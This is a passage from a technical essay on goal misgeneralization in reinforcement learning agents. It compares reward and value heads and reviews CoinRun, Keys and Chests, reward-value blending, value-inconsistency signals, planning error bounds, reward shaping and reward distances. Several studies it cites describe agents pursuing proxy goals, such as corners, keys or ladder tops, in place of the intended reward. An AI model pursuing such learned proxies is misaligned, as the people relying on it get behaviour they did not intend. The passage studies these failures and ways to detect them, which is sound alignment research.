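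All three views can explain this result. On the forecast view, the randomly placed coins supplied the evidence that the critic lacked. On the view that the value head holds the goal, the new rewards changed what the agent valued. On the policy view, they trained the actor directly to go to coins. The experiment measured where the agents went, not how their critics' outputs changed, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that the network could tell a coin from a wall once the difference affected reward during training.

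The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training on similar mazes. In two of three tasks, the agent still pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third task, 1% was enough.

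The original agents may not have ignored the coin completely. In a *CoinRun* replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent picked up randomly placed coins in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a simple policy that randomly mixed moving right with jumping right. But they consider it plausible that the trained agent was just better at surviving, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

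### What a true gap between the heads would require

The CoinRun agents received the correct reward from the game, but they had no reward head. Adding one and training it on the same levels wouldn't reproduce the robot's situation. Every reward of 10 came when the agent was at both the coin and the wall, so a reward head could fit all its labels by detecting either one. If it learned to detect the wall, the reward and value heads would both be wrong.

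For the reward head to be right while the value head is wrong, the two have to learn from different evidence:

| Situation | Reward head's labels | Value head's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches a coin beside the wall | 10 | Return of 10 |
| Agent reaches a coin far from the wall | 10 | None |
| Agent reaches a wall with no coin | 0 | None |

With these labels, the reward head has to learn about coins, but the value head can fit its data equally well by learning about either coins or walls.

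A world model could close the gap by letting a Dreamer-style value head learn from imagined walls with no coin. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists this as an advantage of agents with a world model, which can update their value estimates to match a changed reward model without acting in the environment. This helps only if the reward model is accurate for actions the agent has never taken. A shared encoder might also narrow the gap, because the reward labels would teach it to represent coins in a way the value head could use. A good experiment would therefore test the heads with and without shared layers, and keep states where the coin and wall are apart out of the value head's real and imagined experience.

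No published experiment appears to have trained two heads in this way and then compared them. The closest is in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, where Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a mouse for 50 million steps on mazes with the cheese in or near the top right corner. They then paused training and ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere. GPT-4 compared pairs of the resulting routes, about 1,800 in all, and they trained a reward model on its preferences. For the last 25 million steps, the mouse trained in the original mazes again, with this reward model supplying its reward.

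The reward model's labels thus came from mazes where the cheese and the corner were in different places, while the mouse's own training mazes separated them only as far as the cheese region allowed. For seven of the ten region sizes, the mouse did better in the test mazes than it did with ordinary training. When the cheese was always in the corner, the new reward model made no difference. Even a perfect reward model couldn't have helped much in those mazes, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward.

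The mouse's reward model missed nearly half of GPT-4's clear preferences, although when it scored one route clearly higher, GPT-4's label agreed at least 95% of the time. Nait El Barj and Sautory also judged the mouse by the reward it earned, which shows its policy's goal but not its critic's estimates.

In the CoinRun replication, Armstrong and colleagues gave the agent new experience using a method called ACE. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards, and ACE then produced two guesses about the true reward function, which amounted to "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen guess as its reward, and its success rate rose to 71.7%. An agent that maximised the average of the two guesses, without help from a person, reached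 65.4%.

Together, the two studies suggest that a better reward function changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent also trains in states where the improvement matters. The comparison is loose because the games and methods differ. Armstrong and colleagues' result is also hard to check because ACE is a proprietary algorithm.

### Keys that no longer open anything

The wall in CoinRun never helped the agent earn anything. Sometimes, though, a value estimate is right in training and later goes stale.

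Langosco and colleagues tested this with a game called Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys in a maze, and whenever it reaches a chest while holding a key, it uses up one key to open the chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests, and each key opens one chest, which gives one reward. A value head that learns to add one reward per key is right in this maze. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, only the first three keys an agent collects are worth anything. If the value head still adds one reward per key, it will estimate six rewards for an agent holding all six keys, when only three are available. A perfect reward head would output 0 for picking up a key in both mazes, because only opening a chest is rewarded.

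The trained agents behaved as though the extra keys were still worth having. They went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered their discounted return. Occasionally an agent got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

This looks like Byrnes's worry that an agent will come to value a means for its own sake. But Langosco and colleagues observed only behaviour. They suggest that keys were easier to learn as a target because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. The actor could have learned to collect keys regardless of the critic's estimates in the new mazes.

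### When the reward absorbs the value

The opposite confusion is also possible, where value gets mixed into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage a small amount of mixing can do.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. From the terminal goal, it returns to the common state. The objective is to maximize average reward per step, without discounting.

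With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values in their illustration, an agent that always moves on takes 17 steps per cycle on average, with 15 in the common state and one at each goal. Its average reward is (0 − 1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever averages −1, the worst possible result.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. With no discounting, a state's value is the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average of 1.12. If we set the common state's value to 0, the Bellman equation, with that average subtracted at each step, gives a value of 20 − 1.12 = 18.88 for the terminal goal and −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 = 16.76 for the instrumental goal.

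Now suppose that a learned reward is a blend of 80% true reward and 20% value:

| State | True reward | Value | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 2.55 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.78 |

Under the blended reward, the full cycle averages (2.55 + 19.78)/17 = 1.31 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal gives 2.55 per step. An agent that maximises the blend therefore stays there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step. This happens whenever value makes up more than about 13% of the blend. If ε falls to 1/100, so that the agent takes longer to leave the common state, about 6% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive share of value, the failure occurs once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

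The same values do no harm when a planner uses them as forecasts. At the instrumental goal, a one-step planner compares 16.76 for staying with 18.88 for moving on, so it moves on. A correct value estimate can guide an agent well as a leaf value, but it can ruin the agent's behaviour when the agent receives it, or some fraction of it, as a reward at every step, as with the 16.76 for staying at the instrumental goal.

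This matters for the anchored reward head because human labels can mix up reward and value. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same starting state, and people judge them by reward plus future value, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value. If someone labelling the robot's videos prefers clips that end in kitchens because litter usually goes in the bin there, the reward head may learn to reward kitchens, and it would then be wrong in the locked kitchen too.

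Something like this has happened in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend. They expect the problem to arise when the agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily remain in low-reward states that lead to them.

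One remedy is to treat people's choices as evidence about both reward and value. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model in which a person scores a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. The learner then fits separate reward and value functions to the same choices. This lets the learner account for value without folding it into the reward function, though the result still depends on the model matching how people choose.

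### How consistent the learned goals are

To distinguish goals from collections of habits, Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing two explanations of an agent's path: the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was following a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for paths that went reliably to the goal's old location and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it applies to behaviour, so it can't show whether a value head's errors form a goal.

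A much larger study tested consistency across many choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 on one and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

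To count as consistent, an agent's choices had to fit a single score for each object, with the difference between two scores determining how often the agent picks one object over the other. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the agent should pick A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. When Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

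This is good evidence that wrong goals can be coherent, at least in simple mazes. It also shows that they can last, since agents that trained on a second object still favoured features of the first, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to prefer it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore significantly change an agent's final preferences.

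A forecasting error could still explain why the preference persists. If the second stage of training never includes a red cross, the agent gets no feedback there to correct what it learned about red crosses in the first. Likewise, the robot might still favour kitchens after a later round of training entirely in corridors. Brown and Young also measured choices rather than critic outputs, so their scores describe the policy's preferences.

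Which feature an agent learns to pursue is harder to predict. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young's model predicts preferences from the order and features of the training goals. It worked well on types of training it hadn't been fitted to, but all of them used the same kind of maze.

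Some reported cases do not involve a coherent goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small grid world in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy was a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, and a person could see from its rules that it had learned only that layout. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, it had lost some of its competence, so its behavior is weak evidence that it was pursuing any goal.

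### Training on the levels where goals differ

Placing coins randomly helps because pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the return. But if levels with randomly placed coins are rare, ordinary training does little to correct that goal. Suppose the highest possible return in any maze is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best average return, it may produce this mouse.

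Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the average with regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of up to 1 in the mazes with moved cheese, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable will be within the same margin of the best return under any mix of levels from the same set.

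The proof assumes that the adversary can find the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them. An accurate reward head could help satisfy the second assumption but not the first, and the value head's estimates are undetermined because such levels are lacking.

In practice, the method worked well but not always. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, ordinary training produced mice that sought the corner, but no regret-based method did. The most advanced version could edit existing levels to make new ones, and it computed the best possible return in each maze exactly. It avoided the wrong goal in all three of the study's tasks, even when only 0.001% of the original training levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one.

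The best possible return can be calculated exactly in a small maze but not in most real tasks. When the same level-editing method had to estimate it from the best result seen so far, the method did worse than ordinary training on a new version of Keys and Chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, and the test levels had ten keys and three chests. With so few chests, an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the method underestimates the best possible return. The estimated regret is then small in the levels that should have corrected the agent's preference for keys.

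Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network could help estimate the best return. That network would have to be accurate in levels with many keys and few chests, the same unfamiliar conditions in which a value head is likely to overrate keys.

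## Can the reward head detect or overrule a wrong value head?

An accurate reward head can reveal the robot's mistake about the locked kitchen only if a world model predicts the moments that follow. The reward head scores one moment at a time, so it needs that predicted sequence to check the value head's long-range forecast. If the sequence is too short or wrong, even an accurate reward head is little help in detecting the mistake.

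### Estimating one value in several ways

An agent with a world model can estimate the value of a single state in many ways, as Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*. It can read the value head's output directly, or it can simulate k steps, add up the predicted rewards and finish with the leaf value:

Vₖ(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

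If the world model, reward head and value head are all correct, every k gives the same expected answer, because correct values satisfy the Bellman equation at each step. If the answers differ, at least one component is wrong. Filos and colleagues use the standard deviation of the answers as a warning signal.

Suppose the world model correctly predicts that the robot will stay in the locked kitchen. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0, the estimates for k = 0 to 5 are 8, 7.2, 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 and 4.7, and their standard deviation is about 1.1. If the reward in the kitchen were 0.8 at every step, all six estimates would be 8 and their standard deviation would be 0.

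This check covers more steps than a one-step Bellman residual. In Wan and colleagues' test, where the reward at T1 dropped from 4 to 1, a state five moves away kept its old value of 2.62 and had a residual of zero. The estimates for k = 0 to 4 are also 2.62, but the fifth simulated step reaches the new reward and the estimate drops to 0.66. The agent can also compute the spread for a state it has only imagined, whereas in the kitchen it could measure a residual from experience only after the door had locked.

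Filos and colleagues first tested the signal in a 5-by-5 grid, where they removed every step into one corner cell from the training data. The spread was higher in that cell than in the visited states. With 20 simulated steps, it looked much like the disagreement between separately trained value functions, but it needed only one value function and one model.

They then trained Muesli, an agent with a model similar to MuZero's, on five Procgen games for 100 million frames. The spread over five simulated steps was always low on the training levels and higher on unseen ones. When they trained on more levels, the spread on unseen levels fell and the scores there rose. The spread therefore tracks unfamiliarity, at least on average over a set of levels, but this doesn't establish that the states with the largest spread have the largest value errors.

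An agent can act on the warning by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average estimate. Suppose the robot can also go to a familiar room with a correct value of 5 and no spread. The kitchen's six estimates average 6.2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 5.1, so the robot still picks the kitchen, but subtracting two leaves 4.0, so it picks the familiar room. In the grid, an agent that avoided high spread performed well when Filos and colleagues made the outcomes of moves much more random.

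Adding the spread instead of subtracting it makes an agent explore. On a simulated walking task where only large rewards counted, Dreamer scored 570 out of 1,000, compared with 690 when it planned with the average estimate and 1,000 when it also sought out high spread. A robot that explored this way would have an extra reason to enter the locked kitchen.

### When the estimates agree and are wrong

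The estimates all come from the same few components, so an error that those components share does not make the estimates disagree. For example, the reward head wrongly rewards the poster of a full bin, and every estimate for it is 10.

The same thing can happen with a perfect reward head. Every kitchen door in the training building opened, so the world model may predict that this one will open too and that the robot will soon be back in littered corridors. If 8 is the right value for that predicted future, every estimate will be 8. The reward head correctly scores the litter in each predicted state, but none of those states will occur. The world model and the value head could easily share this mistake because they learned from the same building.

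A discount factor close to 1 also makes the error harder to detect. At γ = 0.997, the kitchen's six estimates range only from 8 to 7.88, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The robot would have to subtract more than 70 standard deviations from the kitchen's value to prefer the room worth 5.

Some training methods remove the signal that disagreement between the value head and the world model would provide. Dreamer learns its values entirely from simulated sequences, which pushes the value head to agree with the world model whether or not the model is right. Other agents add a loss that penalizes disagreement on imagined data. Filos and colleagues prefer to train the model and values on real data and use their disagreement to measure the agent's ignorance. They suggest adding this measure to tree search, which already computes similar estimates.

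Even a large spread doesn't show which component is wrong, because an error in either the value head or the world model alone can produce the same numbers. The robot can treat the spread as a reason for caution, but it needs an independent reason to trust the simulation before it lets the reward head overrule the value head.

### What a longer lookahead can overrule

In a k-step plan, the leaf value has a weight of γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.97 after three steps and takes about 69 steps to fall to one half. TD-MPC2's usual three-step search therefore retains almost all of any error in the leaf value.

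Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a limit on what such errors can cost. The loss is the difference between the return of the best possible policy and that of the planner:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γᵏ) × [C + εₚ/2 + γᵏεᵥ]

Here εᵥ is the largest error in the value head, measured against the best achievable value, and εₚ is how far the search falls short of the best plan by its own scoring. C covers errors in the world model:

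C = εₘ × [Rₘₐₓ(0 + γ + 2γ² + … + (k − 1)γᵏ⁻¹) + kγᵏVₘₐₓ]

εₘ is the largest possible error in the probability the model assigns to any set of next states. Rₘₐₓ and Vₘₐₓ are the largest possible reward and value.

With a perfect model and a perfect search, only the value term remains. The table shows it for γ = 0.99.

| Steps of lookahead | Weight of the leaf value | Largest possible loss per unit of value error |
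|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 198 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 65 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 19 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 5.7 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The loss can exceed the value error itself because the agent plans again at every step and can repeat its mistake. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so a bound on the loss above 100 guarantees nothing. With a value error of 8, the bound is about 520 for a three-step planner and falls below 100 only when the planner looks fifteen steps ahead.

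Longer plans depend more on the world model. If εₘ is 0.001 and values can reach 100, C rises from 0.29 at three steps to 5.0 at 69. The factor in front of the brackets falls as C rises, and for these maximum values the two changes cancel exactly, so model error adds 19.8 to the bound at every k. By this bound, looking further always helps. But εₘ has to cover the model's error in every state, and a model trained without locked kitchens may give the wrong outcome there a probability near 1. With εₘ near 1, the bound is useless at any plan length. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when errors in the value function outweigh errors in the model.

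Their bound assumes correct rewards. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a one-step version that also allows for errors in the predicted cost. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in every cost can add as much as 20 to the loss. An accurate reward head removes this part of the loss, but not the parts caused by wrong transitions and wrong values.

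These bounds are all worst cases, and some are very loose. Lin and colleagues adapted the bound to agents like TD-MPC2, whose critic estimates the value of the current policy network instead of the best achievable value. The value term then grows by a factor of (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)², or about 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The formulas show the direction of an error's effect, but they can't be used to predict how badly a real robot will perform.

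In tests by He and colleagues, MuZero's model predicted the rewards of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly over short stretches, but its errors grew steadily up to the longest stretch tested, which was ten steps in two games and five in Breakout. In the two games tested to ten steps, models saved early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A model may therefore be least reliable for plans that would improve on what the agent already does.

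Filos and colleagues compared simulation lengths more directly. They trained a planning agent, VPN, towards value targets from one simulated step, from five steps, or from the average of several lengths. On a simplified version of Breakout, the scores were 13.8, 4.2 and 22.0 respectively. The five-step targets did worst, even though they gave the value head the least weight. Another method they describe, STEVE, keeps several models and value functions and gives more weight to the lengths on which they agree. It too would be misled if every model predicted an open door.

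### The same wrong value as a shaping reward

A planner could use the value head in a way that, in theory, makes its errors harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved the guarantee behind potential-based shaping: the best policies stay the same if the added reward for each step has the form

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state, including a badly wrong value head. They also proved that an added reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environment, apart from simply rescaling the original reward.

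Klassen (2016) sets out the one-step proof in slides on the paper. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the best policy gives the Bellman equation for the new reward, whose solution is the old Q minus Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The slides also describe an experiment without the matching subtraction, in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

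Suppose the robot stands in a hall and can either bin one piece of litter, after which nothing more happens, or enter the locked kitchen. Let γ be 0.9, and let the value head output 5 for the hall, 8 for the kitchen and 0 for the state after binning.

| Choice | True return | One step plus leaf value | Shaped return over all future steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the litter | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Enter the kitchen | 0 | 7.2 | −5 |

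With the 8 as a leaf value, the robot goes into the kitchen. With the 8 as a potential, the robot receives 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 for going in, then a penalty of 0.8 for every step it stays. Discounted back to the hall, the penalties add up to −7.2, so the total is −5. Binning the litter is still better by 1, the same margin as with the true rewards.

The charges arrive one step at a time, however, and a planner that stops early misses most of them. After k steps, the shaped return is

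true rewards so far + γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the middle term as a bias that arises whenever training uses a finite horizon. This term is the leaf value. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) prove in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that, at any finite horizon, switching a function from a leaf value to a potential changes every plan's score by the same constant, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of plans stays the same. In the hall, a planner with a potential of 8 for the kitchen needs twenty steps before it prefers the litter, just as it would with a leaf value of 8.

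So the guarantee holds only for a planner that follows each path to its end, or far enough that discounting makes the last potential too small to matter. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the original proof covers only infinite horizons and problems with a single absorbing end state. The planner also has to predict that the door will lock, or it won't predict the charges. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every plan would restore the true ranking of the predicted rewards, but the planner would then ignore the value head.

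A short-horizon planner can benefit from the same bias if the potential is good. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* using RockSample, in which an agent earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving the grid. Short-horizon agents tended to leave as soon as they could. A potential that favoured learning about the rocks first kept them in the grid longer and greatly raised their total reward.

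Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learning agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. Experience eventually corrects a bad initial value in states the agent keeps visiting, but the value remains in states missing from its data. Shaping with a wrong value therefore offers no protection in the locked kitchen.

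### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Shaping also makes it harder to compare what the two heads favour. The reward implied by a Q head can differ from the reward head's output at every step, yet both will favour the same policies if one is a rescaled or shaped version of the other. A reward distance is meant to ignore such differences.

The best-known is EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It first replaces each reward function R with

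R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Substituting a shaping term for R gives zero, so any shaping disappears. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

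EPIC combines states at random, so it evaluates steps that can't happen, such as moving from a locked kitchen straight to a corridor in another building. A learned head may output almost anything for such a step. DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance that Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a transition model to keep the comparison close to steps that can occur. This makes it better suited to neural networks, but its result also depends on the transition model's predictions, such as whether the agent can leave the locked kitchen.

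Neither distance gives useful information about a V head, because the reward that the head implies is a pure shaping term, which the adjustment reduces to zero.

Even with a Q head, an EPIC distance of zero doesn't mean that the head is safe to plan with. Suppose the robot's Q head is right everywhere except inside the locked kitchen, where it outputs 8 for every action. With γ = 0.9, its implied reward is −7.2 for entering and 0.8 for each step inside. These rewards cancel over time, and the error is a shaping term, so EPIC ignores it. Ignoring it is right for an agent that picks the action with the highest Q, because the Q head correctly rates entering the kitchen at 0. But a planner that simulates the step and uses the kitchen's 8 as a leaf value will still enter.

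If bootstrapping has passed the error back to the hall, the Q head's value for entering is 7.2 and its implied reward for that step is 0. No negative reward on entry then cancels the implied reward of 0.8 per step inside the kitchen. EPIC could register this as a real difference if the chosen transitions include enough locked kitchens. If only one transition in 10,000 involves one, the correlation will hardly change.

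These distances are therefore poor at detecting a single bad state, for which a residual or a multi-step spread is more useful. The distances would be better for testing whether a value head's errors amount to a goal. A researcher could compare the implied reward with several candidates, such as "litter in the bin" and "being in a kitchen", across many unfamiliar buildings. If the implied reward stayed close to the kitchen candidate and far from the reward head, random error would be a poor explanation for the value head's mistakes.

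However, two rewards can be some distance apart and still lead to identical behaviour in a particular building, because some changes to a reward preserve the best policies in a given task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by working out all such changes.

### Recomputing values from the reward

An agent can also calculate new values from the reward head instead of checking old ones. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, make this possible with very little computation when only the reward has changed. The method represents each step by a list of features φ and the reward as a weighted sum of them, w·φ. The agent learns ψ, the discounted total it expects of each feature under its policy, and the value is then w·ψ.

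Suppose a robot's features count the pieces of paper and glass it bins, and ψ for a corridor is 3 for paper and 2 for glass. If each piece earns 1, the corridor's value is 3 + 2 = 5. If the owners raise the reward for glass to 4, the value becomes 3 + (2 × 4) = 11 without any new experience.

A changed reward may also require a different policy. In Wan and colleagues' test, the old policy leads to T1, so its ψ contains nothing about T2. An agent with a separate stored ψ for reaching each end state could compare 0.66 for T1 with 1.31 for T2 and change direction immediately. Choosing the best of several stored policies is the second part of Barreto and colleagues' method.

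Successor features don't fix the value error in the locked kitchen, because ψ is also a learned forecast. It satisfies a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, and the same successor states are missing. The robot would forecast a discounted total of eight pieces of litter from a room that contains none, though a person might find that forecast easier to question than a bare value of 8.

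Correcting ψ or V for new surroundings requires new transitions, which a world model can supply. The agent simulates a locked kitchen, the reward head assigns it 0, and the value head trains on the result. If each update replaces V with 0 + 0.9V, the estimate falls from 8 to below 1 after twenty updates. The planner needed twenty steps of lookahead for the same reason: each update, like each extra simulated step, multiplies the estimate by γ. At γ = 0.99, both methods need 207. But retraining stores the corrected estimate in the value head, so a three-step planner can use it from then on, while a long search must be repeated at every decision.

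In Sims and colleagues' small experiment, supplying correct values at just 0.4% of the states repaired the whole procedure. Finding those states is the hard part. Dreamer's simulated sequences start from recorded situations and follow the agent's own policy, so they may never include a locked kitchen. Designers can add the cases they think of. An agent could also search its simulations for states with a high spread and train on those first, much as Filos and colleagues' agents did when exploring the real environment. That training will shrink the spread even if the simulated transitions were wrong, so checking the new values also requires some steps in the real environment.

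A reward head trained on labels is a better starting point for checking a value head than a reward recovered from behaviour. Hao and colleagues point out that an expert's behaviour in one environment reveals the reward only up to a change that depends on the state. A researcher has to settle the rest by convention, for example by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If the researcher uses the recovered reward in a second environment, any Bellman error left over from the first goes directly into the new reward. Hao and colleagues reduce this effect by solving for both environments together. A reward head trained on labels doesn't inherit this Bellman error, although it can have errors of its own.

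### Planning on reward alone

The most drastic way to overrule the value head is to remove it. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2018, had no value head or policy network. It learned a world model from images and chose actions by searching for the sequence with the highest total predicted reward over the next twelve steps.

Such a planner treats everything beyond its horizon as worth 0. In the locked kitchen, 0 is correct, so the robot would choose a nearby piece of litter instead. But it would also give a corridor full of litter a score of 0 if the first piece were thirteen steps away. Sikchi and colleagues treat this kind of planning as a special case of their bound in which V is 0 everywhere, so the value error equals the largest true value. Almost any reasonable value head has a smaller worst-case error.

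The first Dreamer agent, from *Dream to Control* (2019), kept a similar world model but added an actor and a value head. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version without the value head. The full agent did well even with short simulated sequences, while the performance of the version without the value head depended much more on their length. Both versions learned an actor from simulated sequences, so comparing them gives better evidence about the value head than comparing Dreamer and PlaNet, which differ in other ways too.

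The MuZero experiments by He and colleagues support the same conclusion. MuZero's ordinary search clearly outperformed its policy network in all three games. When random simulated play replaced the leaf values, the search lost that advantage in Breakout. Random play is a crude substitute and the simulations had a limited length, so this result can't show exactly how much performance depends on the value head.

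Recent control agents such as Newt, EfficientTDMPC and Dreamer 4 still have a value head, and MRS.Q has ten critics. It is harder to find a clean measurement of how much worse any of them would perform without one.
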